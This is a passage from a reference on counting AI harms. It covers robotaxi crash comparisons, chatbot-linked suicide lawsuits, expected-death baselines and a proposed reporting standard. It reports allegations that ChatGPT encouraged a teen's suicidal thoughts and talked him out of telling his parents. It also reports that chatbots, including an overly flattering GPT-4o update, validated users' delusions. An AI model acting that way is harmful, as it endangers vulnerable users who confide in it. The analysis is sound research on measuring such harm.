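Even in driving, these comparisons are possible for very few companies. Cruise and Zoox, another robotaxi company, had to report their crashes, but without full mileage data, nobody could calculate comparable crash rates. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, make up a much smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This comparison shows how the crashes differ but not whether automated vehicles crash less often, so Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location.

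The health assistant in the earlier example would be much harder to assess. Its maker would have no general duty to report that a user had died after bad advice, and might never learn of the death. The maker also wouldn't have to publish how many people asked about a fever, the measure of exposure equivalent to miles driven.

It is also unclear which human the assistant should be compared with. A robotaxi does the same job as a human driver, but the assistant does part of the work of a doctor, a telephone nurse, a search engine and a relative, and without it, different users would have turned to different ones.

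Most importantly, no American state records how often people give bad medical advice, such as telling a relative with sepsis to go back to bed. States have recorded car crashes for decades, so Waymo's researchers could look up how often people crash in Phoenix. Researchers who want a similar baseline for medical advice have to measure it themselves, as Bean and colleagues did when they gave some people a chatbot and left the others to their usual methods.

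## What can be concluded about chatbots and suicide?

American states record nearly every death, so suicide has a human baseline, which bad medical advice lacks. But nobody records which of the people who died had used a chatbot. The publicly known cases come from relatives, lawyers and journalists.

### The deaths in the news and in court

No public body counts suicides linked to chatbots. Stacey Freedenthal, a University of Denver social worker who specialises in suicide, counted 11 that had been publicly linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), she stresses that "linked to" does not mean "caused by".

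The number has grown since then. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Some concern people who are still alive, but even if all 33 were about deaths and none overlapped with Freedenthal's 11, the total would be 44. That total excludes suits against other companies and deaths reported only in newspapers, but the known cases probably number in the dozens.

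The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints from two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general and share long identical passages, and another is about children's data. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel brought the remaining four. In a press release about three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old and the other two concern harm to mental health.

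Families in three cases involving teenagers have made claims about what the chat logs contain. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to one of its characters and that the company had no adequate safeguards for when he talked about suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company later settled, so no jury weighed the evidence.

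Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son Adam, who had died that April at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, both of which could be true even if the Raines' allegations are also true.

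Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in the October suit, lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and continued the conversation after Mathias said he was thinking of suicide. Investigators had Mathias's devices, and the family heard nothing for three months.

No court has found that a chatbot caused a death in any of these three cases. The current argument in San Francisco is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which determines how strict a standard OpenAI has to meet. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, so a state could win without anyone deciding what caused a particular death.

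### How many deaths to expect anyway

Vaccine regulators have long had to deal with deaths and illnesses that follow an exposure used by millions of people. They use observed-versus-expected analysis, which starts by calculating how many cases would have happened without the vaccine:

expected cases = people exposed × usual rate × length of time

In 2021, Pottegård and colleagues compared observed with expected numbers of cardiovascular events and blood clots among 281,264 adults in Denmark and Norway who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. In the 28 days after vaccination, 83 had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, against 86 expected. Seven had a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, against about 0.3 expected. The heart attacks would have looked as suspicious to the patients' families as the vein clots did, but only the vein clots were more common than usual.

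Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, a large number of their users would be expected to die by suicide. The age-adjusted American suicide rate in 2024 was 13.7 per 100,000 people, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026). At that rate, about 13,700 of 100 million users would die by suicide each year, or about 38 a day. If all those users opened a chatbot at least once a week, most of the 13,700 would have used one within days of their deaths.

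A narrower case definition lowers the number but still leaves far more deaths than are publicly known. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turned to language models for their mental health. Chatterjee cites a study in which as many as one in five teenagers and young adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for that purpose. The United States has roughly 25 million people aged 12 to 17.

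| Group | Suicides per 100,000 | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million chatbot users | 13.7 | 13,700 |
| 24 million who use one for mental health | 13.7 | 3,300 |
| 5 million adolescents who use digital tools for mental health | 5.7 | 285 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because people who seek help for their mental health are at higher risk than average. A death after chatbot use is therefore weak evidence on its own, even when the person had confided in the chatbot.

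A widely shared figure of 1,500 deaths a week comes from the same sort of calculation. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* traces it to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who apparently took 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of those people had talked to ChatGPT. People online now repeat this expected number as if it were a count of actual deaths.

Nobody can finish the analysis for chatbots, because the observed number of suicides among users is unknown. Nearly all the users who died never appeared in a lawsuit or a newspaper, so comparing the 44 known cases with the 13,700 expected deaths would wrongly make chatbots look highly protective. Pottegård and colleagues could compare observed and expected numbers for a vaccine because Danish and Norwegian registers record who was vaccinated, on what day, and who later went to hospital.

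### What the national figures can detect

If the individual cases are too incomplete, an obvious alternative is to look at all suicides. The official American totals, from the CDC, have fallen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

| Year | Suicides | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48,344 | |
| 2019 | 47,511 | −833 |
| 2020 | 45,979 | −1,532 |
| 2021 | 48,183 | +2,204 |
| 2022 | 49,476 | +1,293 |
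| 2023 | 49,316 | −160 |
| 2024 | 48,824 | −492 |

If chatbots caused 500 more suicides in 2024 than they prevented, the total without them would have been 48,324, which is 992 fewer than in 2023. If they instead prevented 500 more than they caused, the total without them would have been 49,324, almost the same as in 2023. Neither total would have been unusual, since the average yearly change in the table is about 1,100, up or down. So neither the fall in 2024 nor a rise of the same size could show whether chatbots increased suicides overall.

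In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, the United States launched 988, a three-digit number that people in crisis can call or text. KFF reports more than 19 million contacts by October 2025 and suggests that the line may have contributed to the small decline in suicides. A benefit from 988 could hide a harmful effect of chatbots.

Visits to emergency departments provide more recent data and many more cases. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, analysed records from 3,184 American facilities from 2021 to 2025. The figures are suspected attempts per 10,000 emergency visits of any kind:

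| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 16.6 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| 12–17 | 99.6 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| 18–25 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| 55–64 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 65 and over | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The choice of starting year could be used to blame chatbots or to defend them, because the rate of adolescents' emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts has risen 8% since 2024 but fallen 21% since 2021. The 2021 baseline is a bad one because these visits had risen sharply during the pandemic. Much of the rise since 2024 comes from a 5% fall in adolescents' emergency visits for all reasons. The monthly number of visits for suspected attempts rose by only 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295.

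The age pattern offers little evidence that chatbots have had a large harmful effect. Attempts rose most, in relative terms, among people over 55, who are probably less likely than teenagers to confide in a chatbot. But these data can't rule out a small effect, or a large one on a small group. They also exclude everyone who was not treated in an emergency department, including some of those who died.

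### Studies of people who use chatbots

Researchers have begun to study users directly, and much of the evidence so far comes from people who reported harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. About half came from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four described a suicide second-hand.

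The support group's form for relatives included the question "What is the type of harm caused?", so anyone who completed it had to accept that the chatbot had caused harm. The clinicians agreed perfectly on which accounts described a suicide, but much less on whether the chatbot had encouraged harm (a kappa of 0.44). Where people gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025. This timing is consistent with an effect of the excessively flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI released that April, but the group also began collecting accounts in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events. Morrin and colleagues present the accounts as an early warning and say that the accounts show neither how common such harm is nor what caused it.

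Studies of psychiatric records don't depend on volunteers. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched nearly 11 million clinical notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025 about 53,974 patients in Central Denmark, for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. For 38 of them, two assessors found descriptions compatible with harm, most often delusions (11 patients) and suicidality or self-harm (6). For 32 patients, the notes described uses that seemed constructive, such as relieving loneliness or understanding symptoms.

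Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so 38 and 32 are not estimates of how many patients chatbots harmed or helped. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", and that mentions of chatbots increased partly because staff had become more aware of them. He considers the evidence strong enough to warn people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder about chatbots, though the researchers say they have not documented a causal link.

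The OECD's incident database left out that caution. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says the study of 54,000 patients found that chatbots can worsen symptoms. The entry's automatically generated explanation adds that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions "and even suicides", although the Danish researchers had reported 38 patients and no deaths.

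Yuan, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) because they had a comparison group. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", a companion chatbot, and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these people to others with similar earlier posts, including users of ChatGPT-style chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who had posted about neither. They then used difference-in-differences to check whether the Replika users' language had changed more than the other groups' had.

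The results were mixed. Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching on earlier posts can't remove the effect of something that happened just before a person joined. Someone whose partner has just died may download Replika and become depressed in the same month, even though their earlier posts would have looked like everybody else's. The study also relied on a classifier's judgements of Reddit posts, which don't measure suicide attempts.

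There is also evidence of benefit, with the same kinds of weakness. Speaking of Suicide describes a survey in which 3% of participants said, without being asked, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Another survey covered almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a chatbot. Two-thirds said it had improved their mental health, and 2.9% said it had not. Neither survey could include people who had died after a bad conversation with a chatbot.

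A randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) is more convincing, at least about depression. They gave 210 adults with mental health problems either Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, or a place on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the participants with depression had fallen more than twice as far in the Therabot group. But researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for most ChatGPT users. The trial was also far too small to detect an effect on deaths. Even at ten times the national suicide rate, the expected number of suicides among 210 people in eight weeks is 0.04.

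### Reading the logs, or distrusting them

People who hold chatbots responsible can reasonably answer that the harm could be too small to detect in national statistics. If chatbots contributed to 50 American suicides a year, the total would change by only 0.1%, but the 50 chat logs could still contain clear evidence. Morrin, Østergaard and others argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that some users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks of conversation. A chat log records that process in order, with times, which is more than investigators have for most suicides.

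Some passages in a log are also much stronger evidence than others. If a boy writes that he wants to tell his mother and the chatbot talks him out of it, its reply removed a specific chance of rescue. Few people would ask for a national statistic before blaming an adult who had sent him the same message. The Raines allege a similar exchange.

The case against blaming chatbots for suicides starts from how poorly suicide is understood. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* describes psychiatrists who lost patients without warning, and cites a review in which about half of the people who died had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. If a doctor who has treated a patient for a year can't predict his suicide, a stranger who reads his chats afterwards should be cautious about saying what caused it. People in despair also look for someone to talk to, so many of them would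 have used a chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

Like chatbots, therapists talk to some people who soon die by suicide. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week. That would be almost 5,000 people a year, but nobody concludes that therapy kills them. When a therapist or chatbot prevents a suicide, there is no death certificate or lawsuit to record it, and often no witness. A chatbot could therefore save ten people for each one it harmed and still have a public record made up almost entirely of deaths.

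Techdirt goes too far, though, in saying that there is no evidence a person's hopelessness would have lifted if the chatbot had answered differently. What is said to people may affect their risk of suicide even if nobody can predict who will die, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though doctors can't predict which smokers will get it. Freedenthal notes that in some studies even brief contact between appointments has helped to prevent suicide. If a short message from a clinic can lower the risk, a month of conversation with a chatbot can plausibly raise or lower it.

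If the chat logs contain what the families allege, chatbots have probably contributed to some deaths. However, lawyers chose the published passages, and the rest of a log can change their meaning. Chatbots have probably prevented some deaths as well. Nobody knows whether they have contributed to more deaths than they have prevented, and more cases of either kind would not answer that question.

### Studies that could measure the effect

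In a case-control study, researchers would examine the devices of people who died by suicide and of similar people who are alive, and compare how many in each group had talked to a chatbot about suicide in the previous month. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who died had talked to one. If the comparison group is 1,000 members of the public, perhaps 10 of them had, which gives an odds ratio of 11. If the comparison group is 1,000 people who survived a suicidal crisis, perhaps 80 had, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Most of the apparent danger in the first comparison would then come from despair rather than from the chatbot. The second comparison is much better, but it requires people who were recently suicidal to share their most private conversations, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

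Self-controlled studies compare the same person at different times, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as childhood or a long-standing illness. Researchers could take people treated for a suicide attempt and check whether they had used a chatbot more in the week before the attempt than in a week two months earlier. Vaccine researchers rely on this method because an approaching blood clot doesn't prompt people to get vaccinated. But people do turn to chatbots because a crisis is beginning, so use would rise before an attempt even if chatbots were harmless. Researchers could partly address this by checking whether messages to friends and web searches had risen as much.

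Changes to safeguards could offer a way to avoid that problem. If a company gave a safer version to a random half of its users first, the two halves would be equally desperate on average. But the experiment would need an enormous number of users. With 100 million users, each half would have about 6,850 suicides in a year, and chance alone would typically make the halves differ by about 117. If the old version caused 500 deaths a year among all users, it would cause 250 in its half. Even if the safer version caused none, a one-year experiment would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference. Counting suicide attempts would give an answer sooner, because they are far more common than deaths.

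Withholding a safeguard that a company believes will save lives is hard to defend. However, companies often release updates gradually for technical reasons, and they could randomise the order without delaying anybody much. A rollout that lasts a few days is still too short to reveal an effect on deaths. The American states' chatbot laws also start on different dates, but they offer a useful comparison only if companies change their products state by state.

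Experiments on deaths would also require finding out which users had died. The United States has a National Death Index, which researchers can search for the names and birth dates of people in their studies. Matching a company's accounts to it would supply the missing observed number, and would include the thousands of users whose families never contacted a lawyer. But many accounts have no real name or correct birth date, and some people use several chatbots or delete their chats. Users would also have good reason to object if a company passed on their conversations about suicide, so an independent body would probably have to do the matching and release only totals. OpenAI would have to agree to this while defending 33 lawsuits in which the plaintiffs could ask for the results.

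## What should a published count of AI harms have to state?

Newspapers, databases and companies publish counts of AI harms, but there is no general rule for what they must state alongside the number. A standard for these counts can borrow from the rules health researchers have written for reporting their own estimates and from the OECD's form for reporting AI incidents.

### What existing standards require

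*Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (GATHER; Stevens, Alkema and colleagues, 2016) lists 18 things that researchers should publish with a health estimate that combines several sources, such as the number of deaths due to smoking. Researchers must define what they are estimating, for whom and over what period. They must give their rules for including data, report any ad hoc exclusions and name their funders. They must also explain how to get their data and code, and say which kinds of uncertainty their interval leaves out.

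No item requires a baseline or a comparator. Researchers who use a baseline have to describe it as part of their method, but they have to report results under other baselines only if they calculated any. An estimate of Germany's excess deaths could therefore satisfy all 18 items with a single, badly chosen baseline. Stevens and colleagues say that compliance gives an informed reader enough information to judge a study, but is no sign that the study is good.

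In *Reporting of health estimates prior to GATHER*, Cokljat, Henderson and colleagues (2017) checked 212 studies from before the GATHER checklist existed and found that they reported 47% of its items on average. About 73% of the studies gave a measure of uncertainty, but only 19% specified which sources of uncertainty it covered, and 3% explained how to get the code.

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of a body of medical evidence. A GRADE question must specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025). "Does the health assistant increase sepsis deaths?" is incomplete because it lacks a comparison, such as "compared with a telephone nurse".

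The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes four ratings for evidence, which are high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Assessors then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that researchers left results unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. A series of cases without a control group usually ends up at very low. Most AI incident databases are case series of this kind, so their totals would get the lowest rating as evidence of an effect even if every entry were accurate.

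The rating also determines how strongly authors may word a conclusion. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* lists the usual phrases in a table. A treatment "increases" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably increases" it when certainty is moderate, and "may increase" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, authors write that they are uncertain whether it does. GRADE is less useful for choosing a baseline. Assessors can lower the rating if the people in a study had a different risk from the population of interest, but GRADE doesn't require them to try several baselines.

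The OECD's form is the only one of these written for AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 questions, seven of them mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The optional questions include the date, the country, the name of the AI system, the number of people harmed and the breadth of deployment, on a four-step scale from a pilot project to widespread use.

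The submitter also decides what caused the incident, by ticking one or more of six links such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". Apart from a space for "other", the form has no option for a system that was in use but made no difference. It also has no question about a baseline, a comparator or a rate. That is reasonable for describing one event, since nobody can give a baseline for a single car crash. But anyone who added up the "direct cause" forms and presented the total as a finding would again be making a circular attribution, because the total would only count the submitters' own judgements about cause.

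Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) already follow stricter rules in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They merged 602 candidate entries about AI agents into 487 records and found real harm in 184 of them. Most of the others were vulnerabilities or demonstrations. Among records in which an agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. They calculated that this share could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how they labelled the disputed cases. They decline to give failure rates because nobody knows how many times people have run agents. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and that they have no figure for agreement between coders because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

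### A proposed standard

The standard below is this reference's own synthesis, and no organisation has adopted it.

| | What the publisher states | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case definition, and the date it was fixed | Widening the definition after seeing the cases |
| 2 | Separate tallies of alleged, involved, probable but-for and adjudicated cases | Reading accusations as findings |
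| 3 | Who first made each causal claim, with sources that copy one another merged | Mistaking repetition for confirmation |
| 4 | How often two coders agreed, each blind to the other's answers | Presenting one person's opinion as a measurement |
| 5 | Exposure | Mistaking growth in use for growth in danger |
| 6 | A named comparator | Sliding from "worse than a doctor" to "worse than nothing" |
| 7 | The result under every defensible baseline | Picking the baseline that gives the preferred answer |
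| 8 | Gross and net harm | Letting lives saved hide lives lost, or the reverse |
| 9 | "Cannot be estimated", under a rule fixed in advance | Treating a missing number as zero, or a guess as a number |

The four tallies in the second item need definitions. A case is alleged if somebody says the AI system played a part, and involved if a log or other record confirms that the system did. It is a probable but-for case if the coders judge that, more likely than not, the harm wouldn't have happened without the system. It is adjudicated if a court or regulator has formally found that the system caused the harm. A settlement without an admission doesn't count as adjudication.

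Besides deleting identical articles, the publisher of a count of AI harms has to merge entries that cover the same victim or event. Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to avoid "derivative rewrites" that add no reporting and obscure the original source. But their guide also allows one entry for a whole campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams, and another for a single scam within it. Both entries help people search the archive, but adding them together counts the same victim twice.

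The ninth item could require the publisher to give no rate without exposure data. If some baselines show an increase in harm and others a decrease, the publisher wouldn't say whether the system increased or reduced harm. The publisher would give no estimate at all if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which is also the threshold for abstention in Mengesha and colleagues' evidence tiers.

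### From 200 reports to one sentence

In a hypothetical country, a health agency wants to know how many people died of sepsis in 2026 because of a popular health assistant. In December 2025 it publishes its case definition, which is a death from sepsis within 30 days of the person asking the assistant about a fever. Its comparator is what people did about a fever before the assistant was released. It also lists the three baselines it will use.

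By the end of 2026 the agency has 200 reports, mostly news articles and court filings. Merging reports about the same person leaves 120 deaths. Staff then trace who first made each accusation. It was a relative in 66 cases, a lawyer in 31, a journalist in 14, and a doctor or coroner in 9.

Chat logs show that 70 of the 120 people had asked the assistant about a fever in their last 30 days and that 15 had not. Whether the other 35 had asked is unknown, because the family had wiped the phone or the company would not release the log.

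Two doctors then read the 70 logs and medical files separately, and each decides whether the person would probably have lived without the assistant's answers. Both say yes in 15 cases and no in 45. They disagree on the other 10, where the first doctor says yes in 6 and the second in 4. They agree on 86% of cases, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.65, just short of the minimum of 0.7 that Cokljat and colleagues set for themselves. A third doctor settles the 10 disputed cases and says yes to five, which brings the total to 20. The agency publishes this total with the range of 15 to 25.

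| Tally | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Alleged | 120 |
| Involved | 70 |
| Probable but-for | 20 (15–25) |
| Adjudicated | 1 |

The company reports that 2 million people asked the assistant about a fever that year, so the agency has found one probable but-for death per 100,000 people who asked. There may be many more such deaths. When the agency matches the company's users to the national death register, it finds that 400 of them died of sepsis within 30 days of asking. The reports included only 70 of these deaths.

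The agency states that total gross harm "cannot be estimated" because it has no permission to read the other 330 logs. Scaling up the 20 deaths in proportion, to 114, would be wrong because families are more likely to complain when the log contains a terrible answer. The agency could estimate the total if it had permission to read a random sample of the remaining logs.

The agency can still estimate net harm, because it knows about all 400 deaths:

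| Baseline | Expected deaths | Excess | Excess per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the years before the assistant | 410 | −10 | −0.5 |
| A neighbouring country without the assistant | 390 | +10 | +0.5 |
| Trend from the years before the assistant | 350 | +50 | +2.5 |

Chance alone could move a total of 400 by about 40 in either direction. The net effect is therefore somewhere between 50 fewer deaths and 90 more, and the agency can't say which way it goes. These data allow the following claim:

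> Doctors judged that 20 of the 70 reported sepsis deaths with confirmed use of the assistant would probably not have happened without it. It is uncertain whether the assistant raised or lowered sepsis deaths overall, compared with what people did before.

They do not allow this one:

> The assistant killed 120 people in 2026.

The company would be just as wrong to announce that an official study had found its assistant safe. The study found 20 people who would probably be alive without the assistant, and the net figure is too uncertain to show that the assistant saved anyone else.

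### Would strict rules protect companies?

A company could shrink these tallies by destroying or withholding evidence, so the standard rewards conduct it should discourage. If the company in the example had withheld every log, the number of involved cases could have fallen from 70 to almost none, and the doctors would have had little to judge.

The agency can reduce the problem by publishing the unresolved cases on a separate line, with the company's name and the reason each case is unresolved. It can also calculate how many of them might be but-for cases. If the 35 unresolved deaths resembled the 70 with logs, 10 of them would be probable but-for cases and the total would be 30. If the assistant made the difference in all 35, the total would be 55. This gives companies with harmless logs a good reason to release them, but a company with damning logs might still prefer to remain under suspicion.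 The standard therefore also needs a law that makes companies keep logs and hand them over.

Another objection is that some harms are spread too thinly for any individual case to pass the test. Suppose that CV-screening software cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. If it never helps anyone in the group, 1,000 out of every 100,000 applicants from that group lose an interview because of it. But the software rejects 91,000 of them in total, so each rejected applicant has only about a 1% chance of being one of those 1,000. None of them could show that they would probably have got an interview without the software.

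This objection would defeat a standard that required only case tallies. Under the standard proposed here, the publisher would report no probable but-for cases and an excess of 1,000 lost interviews, and both figures would be correct. But the publisher would need different data to find the excess. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that finding harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report requires surveys and data from the companies that provide the systems.

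Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, may have no identifiable cases and no usable baseline. The publisher would then have to write "cannot be estimated", and people who worry about these harms can fairly object that politicians will overlook such harms. Schünemann and colleagues recommend keeping an important outcome in the table even when there is no evidence about it, because an empty row shows where research is missing. Including the empty row is better than omitting it, but a row with a large number will still attract more attention.

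### Can a small database afford this?

The coding takes less work than it seems to, because two people don't both have to code every item. Cokljat and colleagues had more than 7,000 search results to screen. Two reviewers trained on 200 randomly chosen articles, measured their agreement on another 200, and divided the rest between them. They did the same for the full texts, and each then checked the articles that the other had kept. Kappa was 0.73 for titles and abstracts and 0.83 for full texts. A database with 1,500 incidents could have two volunteers code 150 of them independently and publish how well they agreed.

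Estimating exposure and baselines costs much more, and a small archive will seldom have the money or the access to do it. It can write "not estimated" for those items and publish only the tallies. An archive that people use only to look up incidents, and that publishes no totals, needs none of this. Those who want to claim that AI caused a certain number of deaths, or that the number is rising, should bear most of the expense.

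### Alerts and statistics

The objection that action can't wait is correct, but it applies more to alerts than to statistics. Suppose checking a suspicious pattern of answers takes an engineer a week, and one alert in ten reveals a real fault. The checks are probably worth doing if the fault could kill somebody. But a published statistic in which nine cases out of ten were false would be worse than no statistic. An alert should therefore require much less evidence than a statistic, and a few credible transcripts could be enough to issue one.

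Medicine already separates the strength of the evidence from the decision about what to do. Schünemann and colleagues note that no randomised trial has compared giving antibiotics for sepsis quickly with giving them without hurry. They expect that experts would still strongly recommend speed, because the benefits so clearly outweigh the drawbacks. The more recent *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) treats such cases as exceptions. It says that strong recommendations generally need evidence of high or moderate certainty, and that weaker evidence supports only conditional recommendations except in special circumstances.

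The amount of evidence needed should also depend on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A warning that tells feverish users to call a doctor if they become confused would do little harm if it proved unnecessary, so a company could add it after the first bad transcript. Withdrawing the assistant needs more evidence, because the agency's figures are consistent with anything from 90 lives saved to 50 lost. Even a cautious change can do harm. An assistant that sent everyone with a fever to hospital would never wrongly reassure anybody, but it would fill emergency departments with people who had colds.

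Using two thresholds works only if nobody later reports the total number of alerts as a harm statistic. This can easily happen, because journalists will ask for the total. Whoever publishes the list should give the number of alerts together with how many someone has followed up and how many of those turned out to be real.

### Who should hold the data?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat a reporting system's policy goal and who submits reports to it as separate design decisions. Alerts and statistics have different goals, so there is little reason for the same organisation to run both.

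Alerts should go to the company that can fix the fault and to a regulator that can check whether it did. Aviation offers a model for encouraging them. Pilots and others can voluntarily report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA merges reports about the same event and, as Kumar and colleagues note, warns that the reports cannot show how often such events happen. An AI version would have the same limitation, even if it were run well.

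Counting AI harms requires information that people don't volunteer, including chat logs, the number of users and the deaths of users whose families never complained. AI companies have much of this information, but they have the most to lose from an unfavourable result. Campaigners and security vendors have interests of their own. A national statistics office or public health institute seems the best choice to do the counting, provided it has the legal power to demand company data and isn't controlled by the ministry promoting AI. In Europe it would also need access to the incident reports that now go to separate authorities under the AI Act.

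To protect users' privacy, the office shouldn't collect a copy of every log. Companies could keep the logs. The office could choose a random sample of the users who had died and let two doctors read only those users' conversations in a secure room. Outside researchers could apply to code the same sample again.
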